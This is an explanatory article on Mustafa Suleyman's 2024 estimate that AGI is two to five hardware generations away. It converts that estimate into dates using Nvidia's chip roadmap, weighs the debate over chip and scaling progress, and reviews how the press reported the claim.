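# Mustafa Suleyman's 2024 estimate of AGI within two to five hardware generations

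## What Suleyman said in December 2024 and what he meant by AGI

In December 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said he did not think anyone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Nvidia's GB200, then the newest hardware for AI. He thought AGI would become plausible sometime in the next two to five generations of chips. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, but speakers define it differently, which explains some of the apparent disagreement about chips. Suleyman gave the estimate on Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. Its host, Nilay Patel, published a lightly edited transcript as *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*.

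Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and then spent several years as a Google vice-president. He left in 2022 to start the AI company Inflection. In March 2024 he moved to Microsoft with most of Inflection's staff, under a deal in which Microsoft licensed Inflection's core technology but did not buy the company. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees that Suleyman would run a new organisation, Microsoft AI, responsible for the Copilot assistant and the company's other consumer AI products and research. He still held the post in September 2026, when Herrera (2026) reported an interview with him for Fortune in *Microsoft AI chief*.

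The GB200, which NVIDIA (2024) announced in March of that year, is a package that joins two B200 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models) to one central processor. The B200 uses Nvidia's Blackwell design, the successor to its 2022 Hopper design. Customers could buy GB200s in racks of 36, whose 72 GPUs worked together as one very large GPU. Nvidia advertised up to thirty times the performance of the same number of Hopper chips, a best-case figure for running large language models. Microsoft was among the first cloud companies in line for Blackwell, so Suleyman was ruling out AGI on the best hardware that his employer was bringing into its data centres.

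### The claim from Reddit

Suleyman's estimate was a reply to a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner. On 31 October 2024, Altman and several colleagues answered questions from the public in an "ask me anything" session (AMA) on Reddit. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), records the date and the participants. According to Drecksler's *Highlights from OpenAI's Ask Me Anything on Reddit*, one user asked, "Is AGI achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different?" Altman replied, "we believe it is achievable with current hardware". Neowin's *Sam Altman and OpenAI executives outline future plans in Reddit AMA* gives the same answer but has "currently known hardware" in the question.

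The question offered a choice between known hardware and something entirely different, so it was about types of hardware rather than the latest chips. Read as a reply to that question, Altman's sentence may mean only that AGI needs no new type of machine, and that GPUs and their ordinary successors will do. Read alone, with "current" in place of "known", it means that the chips of late 2024 were good enough. One line on Reddit isn't enough to tell which he meant, and he didn't say how many chips it would take. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* set the answer beside a far larger ambition attributed to him, of $7 trillion and 36 new semiconductor plants. According to the forum's summary, OpenAI's team also said that a breakthrough in architecture, perhaps one that existing models propose, might help.

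Patel put Altman's claim to Suleyman at the start of the Decoder episode released on 9 December 2024. The Reddit session was OpenAI's, and there is no known record of Suleyman giving his AGI estimate on Reddit. The mix-up probably comes from The Verge's news item about the interview, *Microsoft's AI boss and Sam Altman disagree on what it takes*, which mentions Suleyman, Altman and the Reddit AMA together in its first sentence.

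### The answer

Suleyman began by asking what "current hardware" meant. Patel said, "Within one or two generations of what we have now." This definition is generous because it includes chips that nobody could yet buy, which makes the claim about machines a few years off rather than those of 2024.

Suleyman's eight-sentence reply made claims that varied considerably in strength. He began with the firmest, "I don't think it can be done on [Nvidia] GB200s", but gave no reason, such as what the GB200 lacks or how much computing AGI would need. He then said AGI was going to be "plausible at some point in the next two to five generations". This is weaker than predicting that AGI will arrive in that time, since something can be plausible for years without happening, and he attached no probability to any point in the range.

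He then converted generations into years, at 18 to 24 months each. He did not want to say there was a high probability of AGI in two years. He gave his estimate as "within the next five to seven years", and said five generations might take as long as ten years, "depending on how things go". Five to seven years reads as his central guess and ten years as the outer limit. He seems to have been converting as he talked. The edited text has "since each generation takes 18 to 24 months now", as if the years followed from the generations. The machine transcript of the audio, on the episode page for The Verge's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser* (2024), has the looser "which is, you know" in place of "since".

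He then gave a reason for caution, saying "We really are facing increasingly tough challenges with these chips". He did not expect progress, or what a dollar buys, to improve as linearly as before. He ended less cautiously: "But things are accelerating very fast. So, I agree with that sentiment."

That ending is hard to reconcile with a headline about two men who disagree. The Verge's news item ends its quotation at "depending on how things go", leaving out both the worry about chips and the agreement. Suleyman did not say which sentiment he shared. He most likely meant the idea Patel had just put to him, that AGI was within a generation or two of present hardware, or at least the optimism behind it.

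Under Patel's definition of current hardware, the two positions overlap. If AGI first runs on the second generation of chips after the GB200, Altman's claim, as Suleyman heard it, would be right, because Patel would count that generation as current. Suleyman would also be right, because his range starts at two generations. If AGI first runs on the GB200 or its immediate successor, only Altman would be right. If it needs the third, fourth or fifth generation, it would fall inside Suleyman's range but outside Patel's definition. If Altman meant the chips that existed in October 2024, the two men disagreed outright. Even then, a late arrival would not strictly refute Altman, because he said the hardware was sufficient but gave no date in that answer for when anyone would make full use of it.

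Patel asked for a range, "So, between two and 10 years, you think?" Suleyman declined to give one, saying the uncertainty was so high that any "categorical declarations" struck him as ungrounded and "over the top". Just before this reply, the audio transcript has an unfinished "I think that's the right". The transcript does not label its speakers, but the words fit Suleyman, who may have started to accept the range and then changed his mind. Patel kept using "between two and 10 years" as though they had agreed on it, and Suleyman did not object. But the phrase was Patel's, and Suleyman had just declined to call AGI likely within two years.

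Suleyman measured the distance to AGI in hardware generations partly because the question was about hardware. He also believed, as he told Patel later in the conversation, that the size of a model, counted in the arithmetic operations that go into it, is "by far the overriding predictor of capability performance". He expected large gains from training runs up to a hundred times bigger. If capability follows computing in this way, better chips bring AGI closer by making each operation cheaper. He thought models would also need lasting memory and a second system to monitor and steer them as they worked, and he regarded much of this as "kind of an engineering issue now". He called it an open question whether language models could produce new ideas unprompted, though he was optimistic.

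### What he counted as AGI

Patel asked why work on anything else if AGI might be so close, since everything would be different after it: "We're through the singularity now". Suleyman answered that it depends on the definition of AGI. He defined it as a general-purpose learning system that can do well in "all human-level training environments".

In machine learning, a "training environment" is a real or simulated setting in which a system acts, gets feedback and improves. Suleyman used the term broadly. A little later he gave making a table and playing baseball with a friend as examples of environments that require intelligence, and he meant to include physical tasks like these. The edited transcript confusingly reads "So, knowledge work, by the way, that includes physical labor", as if physical labour were a kind of knowledge work. In the audio transcript, he ends one sentence with "knowledge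 work" and begins another to say that the definition includes physical labour.

This is a high bar because the word "all" allows no exceptions, and including physical labour brings in robots. Suleyman said that "a lot of my skepticism" had to do with the progress and complexity of getting things done in robotics, so some of the wait he had in mind may have little to do with Nvidia's data-centre chips. A faster GPU can help train a better model for controlling a robot's hand, but somebody still has to build a hand that is cheap and does not break. He never said how much of the two to five generations he was allowing for robots and how much for computing, so one cannot use his estimate to work out a date for AI that does only desk work.

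Suleyman distinguished AGI from the singularity, which he described as a system that repeatedly improves itself and very quickly leaves anything like human intelligence behind. AGI as he defined it requires none of this, since a system could match people in every environment and stay at that level. For the same reason, he kept his distance from talk of artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, saying "I think they're very different things." He thought AGI had become "so dramatized" that people lost sight of what particular systems can do. He said he would rather build AI companions that are useful to people than pursue a "theoretical super intelligence quest", a natural preference for an executive in charge of consumer products. In his introduction, Patel remarked that separating AGI from superintelligence "feels like another kind of redefinition".

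Suleyman also gave a separate forecast for a system short of AGI. He could "well imagine" AI that learns, without much hand-written prompting, to perform well in "a very wide range of environments". This would not necessarily be AGI, but it would mean that within five to ten years AI "could likely" perform most human knowledge work, which is work done mainly with information, such as law, accounting or programming. His AGI would do more, since it covers all knowledge work and also physical labour.

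Suleyman gave five to seven years for AGI and, a minute or so later, five to ten years for AI to do most knowledge work, though one would expect the knowledge work to come first because it is easier. A charitable reading is that he required more confidence for the knowledge-work forecast, since he called that outcome "likely" by the end of its window and AGI merely "plausible". But he also said he thought AGI would come within five to seven years, which sounds like more than plausibility. The simpler explanation is that these were round numbers from a live conversation, which is how he asked people to take them.

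Altman, meanwhile, had been playing down AGI. On 4 December 2024, five days before the Decoder episode came out, he spoke to Andrew Ross Sorkin on stage at a New York Times conference. The newspaper's page for the recording, DealBook Summit's *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), describes AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. But Heath's Verge article, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, reports that Altman guessed AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Afterwards, Altman said, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with faster growth, and then comes "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence". He thought economic disruption would take a while because there is a lot of inertia in society.

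Heath took this as a retreat from OpenAI's earlier, more ambitious claim that AGI would "automate the great majority of intellectual labor", and concluded that OpenAI now used "superintelligence" for what it once called AGI. He added that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it a commercial reason to declare AGI early. His conclusion about definitions goes slightly beyond the quotations. Altman was talking about the consequences of AGI, and a person could keep the old definition while believing that offices and governments change slowly. Still, if a machine that automates most intellectual labour arrives and little changes for a couple of years, either society is very slow to adapt or the machine is less capable than the definition suggests.

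Suleyman's definition of AGI includes physical labour, which even OpenAI's older wording does not require. A system that could do all of a law firm's paperwork and most other office work, but could not fold a shirt, would satisfy "the great majority of intellectual labor" and fail Suleyman's test. Altman could therefore be right that current hardware is enough for AGI as OpenAI described it, and Suleyman could also be right that AGI as he defines it needs at least two more generations of chips.

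## From chip generations to calendar dates

Suleyman gave his estimate in hardware generations, so the dates depend on how long a generation lasts. He put that at 18 to 24 months. Counting from December 2024, two generations would take three to four years, ending between December 2027 and December 2028, and five would take seven and a half to ten years, ending between mid-2032 and December 2034. AGI as he defined it would therefore become plausible between the end of 2027 and the end of 2034.

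His "five to seven years" is a narrower window, December 2029 to December 2031. Five years is 2.5 generations if each lasts 24 months, and seven years is about 4.7 generations if each lasts 18, so the window leaves out both ends of the range he had just given. The gap is larger at the early end, because even at the slower pace two generations take only four years. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* gave only the far end of the window in its headline, which makes December 2031 look like a deadline, although Suleyman had also allowed for ten years.

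Patel's "two years" does not follow from the calculation, which gives a minimum of three. Two generations would take two years if each lasted one year, but five would then take five years, not Patel's upper figure of ten.

"Within the decade" is also a risky summary because it is ambiguous. It can mean within ten years of the interview, by December 2034, which is Suleyman's outer limit. It can also mean before 2030, which excludes nearly all of his five-to-seven-year window and leaves time for only two or three generations.

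### Yearly products and new designs

In March 2026, Nvidia was on course to introduce a new GPU design every couple of years and update its AI GPUs every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Five generations would therefore pass about twice as fast if every yearly product counts as a generation than if only new designs do.

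The yearly schedule was public well before Suleyman spoke. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) traces it to a roadmap Nvidia released in October 2023. In June 2024 Nvidia extended the roadmap to 2027 and named Rubin, the design that follows Blackwell. The table compares both counts with Suleyman's arithmetic. The dates up to 2028 come from Nvidia's roadmap, and the later ones are extrapolations.

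| Generations after the GB200 | At 18 to 24 months each | Every yearly product | New designs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to December 2026 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | Rubin, 2026 |
| 2 | December 2027 to December 2028 | Vera Rubin, 2026 | Feynman, 2028 |
| 3 | June 2029 to December 2030 | Rubin Ultra, 2027 | about 2030 |
| 4 | December 2030 to December 2032 | Feynman, 2028 | about 2032 |
| 5 | June 2032 to December 2034 | about 2029 | about 2034 |

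Vera Rubin combines the Rubin GPU with Nvidia's new Vera central processor. The fifth yearly product would presumably be an updated Feynman. The Next Platform expects a "Feynman Ultra", but Nvidia didn't mention one when it presented the roadmap in March 2026.

By "generations", Suleyman almost certainly meant new chip designs, not yearly products. Nvidia's designs date from 2022 (Hopper), 2024 (Blackwell) and 2026 (Rubin). That two-year gap is the slower end of his 18 to 24 months, and every date in the last column is compatible with his calculation. Counting yearly products would make the whole window earlier, between 2026 and 2029. His "five to seven years" would then mean five to seven generations, although he had just given five as the maximum.

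Nvidia's executives are less consistent about what counts as a generation. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, said "The next generation from here is Feynman" when he presented the roadmap in March 2026, which skips Rubin Ultra. But in November 2025 Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had called Blackwell Ultra "our leading architecture" and plain Blackwell the "prior" one, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. By her usage, a yearly update is also a generation.

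The engineering mostly supports the slower count. According to The Next Platform, Rubin Ultra, as Nvidia then planned it, simply doubles the number of Rubin chips in each package from two to four. Feynman is a bigger change, with stacked chips, custom memory and a new central processor. Still, a company buying computing power may care little whether it comes from a new design or more of the old one, so the yearly count isn't absurd.

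### The count at the end of 2026

Vera Rubin arrived roughly when the next generation was due by Suleyman's arithmetic. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that shipments began during the quarter that ended on 25 October. They therefore began about 20 to 22 months after the Decoder interview.

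These were more than samples, as Vera Rubin's sales in its first quarter reached $20 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion. The sales matched Nvidia's August forecast, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Blackwood lists racks in operation at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, but notes that Nvidia didn't say how many systems it shipped.

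Counting generations by year, two have passed by December 2026, so Suleyman's window opened this year. Only one has passed if generations are counted by design, and the window then opens with Feynman in 2028. Introducing the Decoder episode, Patel described Suleyman's timeframe as "much longer" than Altman's, which is fair only if a generation means a design.

The next dates on the roadmap are Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia still held to both in November. Huang's resignation had become public five days before the results. Kress, now also interim chief executive, told investors that plans had not changed and that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Kerravala thinks Nvidia has shown that it can carry out its existing plans without its founder, but not who will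 decide what comes after them.

The timing of Rubin Ultra, or at least of the rack Nvidia designed for it, is less certain. The current rack, Oberon, connects 72 GPUs, and its planned successor, Kyber, would connect 144. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with the midplane, a large circuit board that replaces the cables inside the rack.

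*SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a fuller account in Chinese by 龙, explains why the board is hard to replace or make. Connecting 144 GPUs without it would take more than 20,000 copper cables, and the board itself has 78 layers. Nvidia had tried putting two Oberon racks back to back as a stopgap, but dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of running it. SemiAnalysis also said Nvidia had cancelled the four-chip Rubin Ultra and kept a two-chip version with about half the performance, to be sold in Oberon racks.

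Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Suppliers in Taiwan said a late rack was unlikely to alter the chip schedule (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*). A week later Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber rumour (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November Nvidia said the roadmap was on track, also without mentioning Kyber. No later report seems to have established when the rack will ship.

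The delay affects the yearly count if a generation means a complete system, which is how Nvidia sells its best hardware. The third step would then slip to 2028, the same year as the fourth. The reported cancellation may matter more. The four-chip Rubin Ultra was supposed to double the peak speed of ordinary Rubin, so a version with half its performance would be about as fast as the chip it replaces. If SemiAnalysis is right, the 2027 product will hardly count as a new generation. The design count skips Rubin Ultra and depends only on Feynman arriving in 2028.

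### The lag between a chip and a model

Models trained on a new chip come out later than the chip itself. Developers have to wait for Nvidia to make the chips in large numbers, then install them, train a model for months and test it. For example, the first systems with Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, went on sale in October 2022. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released 21 months later, in July 2024.

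Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell (the GB200's family) needed. But installation was never most of the wait. If the wait were still 21 months, the first big models trained on Vera Rubin would come out in mid-2028. If Feynman ships in the second half of 2028, the first models trained on it would follow in 2030.

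That last date falls within Suleyman's five to seven years. If he was thinking of finished models rather than chips, the lag may explain why his guess in years starts later than two generations would. He didn't say he was, and the lag doesn't explain the other end of his range. The first models from a fifth design in 2034 would arrive in 2035 or 2036, beyond the ten years he allowed.

Suleyman doubted that AGI could "be done on" GB200s, which might refer to training it or to running it. A developer can move an existing model to new chips far faster than it can train a new one. If the obstacle is the cost or speed of running AGI, a new chip generation could remove it within months of release.

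### Chips from other companies

Suleyman named an Nvidia product, but some of the companies most likely to build AGI also design their own chips, on different schedules. Google made the sixth generation of its TPUs (tensor processing units), Trillium, generally available to cloud customers in December 2024 and the seventh, Ironwood, in November 2025. Amazon released Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. Microsoft has been slower. It unveiled its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023 and Maia 200 26 months later, in January 2026, which is slightly longer than Suleyman's range.

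Two generations can therefore mean two years at Google or Amazon and more than four at Microsoft. They also don't represent equal amounts of progress, since each company decides how much improvement deserves a new number. Suleyman still uses the GB200 for comparison, and has said that Microsoft's own models get 1.4 times as much performance per watt from Maia 200 as from the GB200.

A company that makes its own chips can also avoid much of the lag. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 model two days after the Decoder episode came out. It had trained Gemini 2.0 on Trillium, which became generally available to cloud customers the same week. If the lag is measured from that availability date, as it was for Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 had none, because Google had been using the chips before its customers could.

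Problems at Nvidia would not necessarily hold these companies back. SemiAnalysis said that without Kyber, Nvidia had no proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra chips into a single system, and that AMD's and Google's next chips might overtake Nvidia's in this respect. If a developer reached AGI on Google's hardware in 2028, counting how many of Suleyman's generations it had taken would require deciding which Nvidia chip that hardware most resembled.

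## Whether AGI has to wait for better chips

Suleyman's doubt about GB200s needs to be tested separately for training an AGI and for running one, because the two place very different demands on hardware. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for months, while running one takes far fewer, often a single rack, because the model only has to process incoming requests.

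### Running an AGI on a GB200

One way to judge whether a chip is fast enough is to compare it with the brain. Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. His methods mostly gave answers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

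Tirumala and Wong (2024), in a conference talk for Nvidia, gave the GB200's peak speed as 20 petaFLOPS, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, in the eight-bit arithmetic that AI developers often use. That figure assumes the chip saves time by skipping zeros. Without this shortcut, its peak is about 10¹⁶, which is ten times Carlsmith's central figure. A rack of 36 GB200s exceeds the top of his main range.

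According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), chips running models often use less than 10% of their capacity. At 5% of capacity, one GB200 would do half of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a rack would do 18 times Carlsmith's figure. If his estimate is roughly right, a rack of GB200s is fast enough.

Faster hardware does not by itself make a model more capable. A rack performs as many operations per second with an untrained model, which can do nothing useful, as with a trained one. Operations per second also don't measure how fast memory can supply data. Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods of running models on less memory, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that designers can easily add arithmetic units to a chip but cannot feed them data fast enough to use them fully.

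New chips make a larger difference to what a model costs to run. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a provisional test with Kimi K3, a large open model. Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as much text per watt as the GB300 (the Blackwell Ultra successor to the GB200) at the same response speed. A gain of that size could make an AGI cheaper than the people whose work it does. Even then, AGI might have been possible on the older chip at a higher cost.

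### What a generation adds to training

The standard measure for training is MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons that time how long a system takes to train a model to a given accuracy. Vera Rubin was first included in November 2026. In the test based on DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, 1,024 Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes and the same number of GB300 GPUs took 8.03, according to NVIDIA (2026). The Rubin GPUs were thus 1.94 times as fast, which the company rounds to two.

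The per-GPU gains on the other six tests were smaller, between 1.4 and 1.6 times. These tests included smaller language models, an image generator, a recommendation system and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. NVIDIA lists one GPU count per test, from 64 to 1,024, so each comparison appears to use equal numbers of chips, but the company states this explicitly only for DeepSeek-V3.

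The GB300 is a demanding baseline because it already improves on the GB200, the chip Suleyman named. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reported that the GB300 trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. If that gain and Vera Rubin's best gain over the GB300 applied to the same task, Vera Rubin would be about 3.1 times as fast as the GB200. That figure is fairer if a generation means a new design, which covers two yearly products.

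The table shows how these gains compound. Its last column gives the total gain over five generations as a number of tenfold increases, so a hundredfold gain would count as two.

| Gain per generation | After two generations | After five generations | Tenfold steps after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.25 times | 7.6 times | 0.9 |
| 2 times | 4 times | 32 times | 1.5 |
| 3.1 times (best case per new design) | 9.6 times | about 290 times | 2.5 |

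The bottom row is generous. It takes the best result from two separate comparisons and assumes that Nvidia can repeat it five times.

### How much of the progress comes from chips

Suleyman returned to the Decoder podcast in June 2026 for the episode *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. He said that progress was "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar step up in performance. By that rule, a chip that is twice as fast would give roughly a third of a step, and five doublings, a 32-fold increase, would give roughly one and a half steps.

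He also said that developers had increased the compute behind essentially the same general-purpose architecture a trillionfold in 15 years, or 12 tenfold steps. At that average pace, one and a half steps take less than two years, while five chip generations, as he counted them, take at least seven and a half years.

Training compute grows faster than chips improve, mostly because developers use more chips for longer. In May 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, compute would grow 8 to 25 times over the 18 to 24 months that Suleyman allowed for a generation, while the new chip contributes perhaps a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed training runs of two to nine months because runs had been getting longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*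 puts the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 at 1.9 million GPUs in GB200s and 1.5 million in GB300s.

The MLPerf results show that more chips can easily substitute for better ones. Koparkar reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut the DeepSeek-V3 time from 16 minutes to about four. A developer that quadruples its chips therefore gains about as much as one that waits for two generations that each double performance. Nvidia set the fastest time on that test with the older GB300, because it used 10,240 of them. Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, entered a system of the same size built from GB200s.

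In the 2024 interview, Suleyman told Patel that only three or four labs would have the resources for a single training run of 10²⁷ operations. Suppose one of them has 100,000 GPUs of the kind in the GB200 and uses 20% of their capacity, which is about what Together AI reports for recent large training runs. By a rough calculation, each GPU then does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and the run takes just under four months. With chips twice as fast, the lab could train the same model in two months, or buy half as many chips and train it in four.

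Better algorithms add to this without new hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over 18 to 24 months, that cuts the compute needed by a factor of five to eight, again more than the chip provides. A chip's measured speed also depends partly on software. After submitting its Vera Rubin results, NVIDIA reran three of the tests with newer software and got faster times from the same hardware.

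A chip generation is mostly a stand-in for time and spending. The GB200 doesn't set a maximum size for training runs, and by the time a new chip arrives, the field has usually gained more from larger budgets and better methods than from the chip. Suleyman's "two to five generations" makes most sense as a guess at how long better chips, larger budgets and better methods would together take to produce AGI.

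A new chip could be a real threshold in one situation, when a developer has reached the limit of its money or electricity supply. The developer then can't make up for slow chips by buying more of them, so it needs a more efficient chip to train a larger model. Suleyman may have had something like this in mind, since in the same interview he described the power needed as hundreds of megawatts and soon gigawatts. But he did not say that GB200s would run into such a limit.

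### The dispute over whether chips can keep improving

Dettmers thinks GPU improvement is almost over. He argues that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that the gains since then came from features designers can add only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying matrices, and shorter numbers, which went from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Shorter numbers let a chip do more arithmetic with the same memory, but he says further changes of this kind will only trade memory against speed. He saw some room for improvement left in the design of racks and data centres, and expected it to run out in 2026 or 2027.

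Dettmers bases his conclusion about AI on the same curve as Suleyman. If each equal step in performance takes ten times as much compute as the last, it also costs ten times as much unless chips get cheaper to use. For years they did, which kept scaling affordable. Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that without further savings of this kind, developers had one or perhaps two more years of scaling before further steps became physically infeasible. Both can be right about the curve, since Suleyman emphasizes the next gain in performance and Dettmers emphasizes how much it would cost.

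Epoch AI's older *Predicting GPU Performance* also predicts an end to GPU progress, but with a wider range of dates, between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. Suleyman's two to five generations cover almost exactly the same period. The forecast is based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and covers 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the gains from using fewer bits per number, which Dettmers considers exhausted.

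Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's research on low-level GPU software, replied to this kind of pessimism within days. According to Together AI, he argued that developers were wasting most of the hardware they already had. Recent large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity. He expected large savings from designing software and hardware together and from training with four-bit numbers. He also noted that the models of late 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs could do.

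Fu's figures show that AI could keep improving for a time after chips stopped improving, but not that chips themselves will keep improving. This also counts against Suleyman's claim, because existing chips such as the GB200 have a good deal of unused capacity. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100%, which no real system reaches, would multiply useful compute by five, or about 0.7 of a tenfold step. Developers can make that gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list. Fu and Dettmers are closer on the practical value of AI. On a January 2026 podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, both said that the benefit of AI agents depended on how people used them.

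Vera Rubin is an early test of Dettmers's forecast. He had written that the last generation of significant GPU improvements had essentially come and gone, but eleven months later Vera Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per chip. This counts against him, but less than it seems to, because his claim was about performance per dollar and the MLPerf times do not account for price. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that better GPU performance has generally meant higher energy use and higher prices. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much is no progress by Dettmers's measure. The tenfold gain per watt in running Kimi K3 is harder for him to explain, though some of it may come from the rack design he had allowed for. His deadline for scaling has not passed, but the plateau he thought he could see did not appear in 2026.

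If Dettmers is right about chips, the third, fourth and fifth hardware generations in Suleyman's estimate would add very little, and a developer that had failed to build AGI on the second would gain almost nothing by waiting for them. It would need better methods or more chips of the kind it already had.

### What GB200s have produced so far

Developers seldom say exactly which chips they used to train a model, but in February 2026 OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built mainly for programming, on racks of GB200s and was running it on them too. In OpenAI's test of the model on GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, graders judged its work as good as or better than a professional's in about 71% of comparisons.

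Later models are also evidence about what Blackwell can do. Vera Rubin arrived too late for anyone to have trained and released a major model on it by December 2026, so the leading models trained on Nvidia hardware must have used Blackwell or older chips. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics.

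In June, Suleyman told Decoder that AI had reached human performance on many coding tasks in the previous six months, and that his assistant's daily briefing was better than what his chief of staff could produce. Patel disagreed with much of this. He argued that success in programming may not carry over to law, because a computer can check whether code runs but a judge does not check legal writing in that way. Suleyman replied that code also has to be well designed and do what the customer wanted, which no automatic check can settle, and that models had improved at both anyway.

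None of this refutes his claim about GB200s, because his definition of AGI includes physical labour. The claim is also very hard to confirm. One AGI trained on GB200s would disprove it, but years without one would show only that nobody had found the right method, and people will probably keep using the chips for years while they look for it.

Robots are much further from his standard than office software is. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained simulated robots to do 50 household chores, many with a long series of steps. The winning entry, from Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished chores. Robots have probably improved in the year since, but chores are also easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

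Faster data-centre chips can give robots more simulated practice, but a real robot learning to load a dishwasher still handles one plate at a time.

Dettmers agrees with Suleyman that AGI should include physical work, and thinks this requirement makes AGI less likely. He says that engineers have already solved most robotics problems in controlled settings such as factories, where specialised machines beat general-purpose ones. Many of the unsolved problems, in his view, aren't worth the cost of solving. Robots still can't stitch the sleeves onto a T-shirt, for example, but he thinks automating that job would bring little economic benefit. Since AGI in Suleyman's sense has to cover such work, companies' lack of reason to automate it could delay AGI, however many generations of chips Nvidia produces.

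## How others responded and what Suleyman has forecast since

Most people who heard about Suleyman's estimate in December 2024 got it from headlines, which differed. The Verge, which had conducted the interview, presented the estimate as a disagreement with Altman and said that AGI could take as long as ten years, Suleyman's outer limit rather than his best guess.

Business Insider's *Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman says Sam Altman's AGI timeline is plausible* (2024) appeared a day later, with a full headline that adds "but not probable". Suleyman had suggested that AGI was plausible within the next two to five hardware generations, but doubted that it was probable within the next two years. The headline applies both words to Altman's timeline, although Altman had given no date on Reddit.

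Windows Central, which used "AGI within 7 years" in its headline, dropped Suleyman's hedges and said in its summary that AGI "will be achieved" in five to seven years. It also misquoted him by omitting the words "I don't want to say", which come before "I think it's a high probability that it's two years away" in the transcript. The article therefore quotes him as calling AGI highly probable within two years, not the seven in its headline.

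There seems to be no direct reply on record from Altman or from any researcher or forecaster. Windows Central compared Suleyman's estimate with earlier dates from Altman (2025) and from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic (2026 or 2027), which made Suleyman look cautious. *The case for AGI by 2030*, an introduction to the debate, quotes Altman in January 2025 as saying "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". It also notes that Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and still runs it, had moved from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably three to five years away" by January. Suleyman's estimate of five to seven years fell between those two forecasts.

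### The contract behind the disagreement

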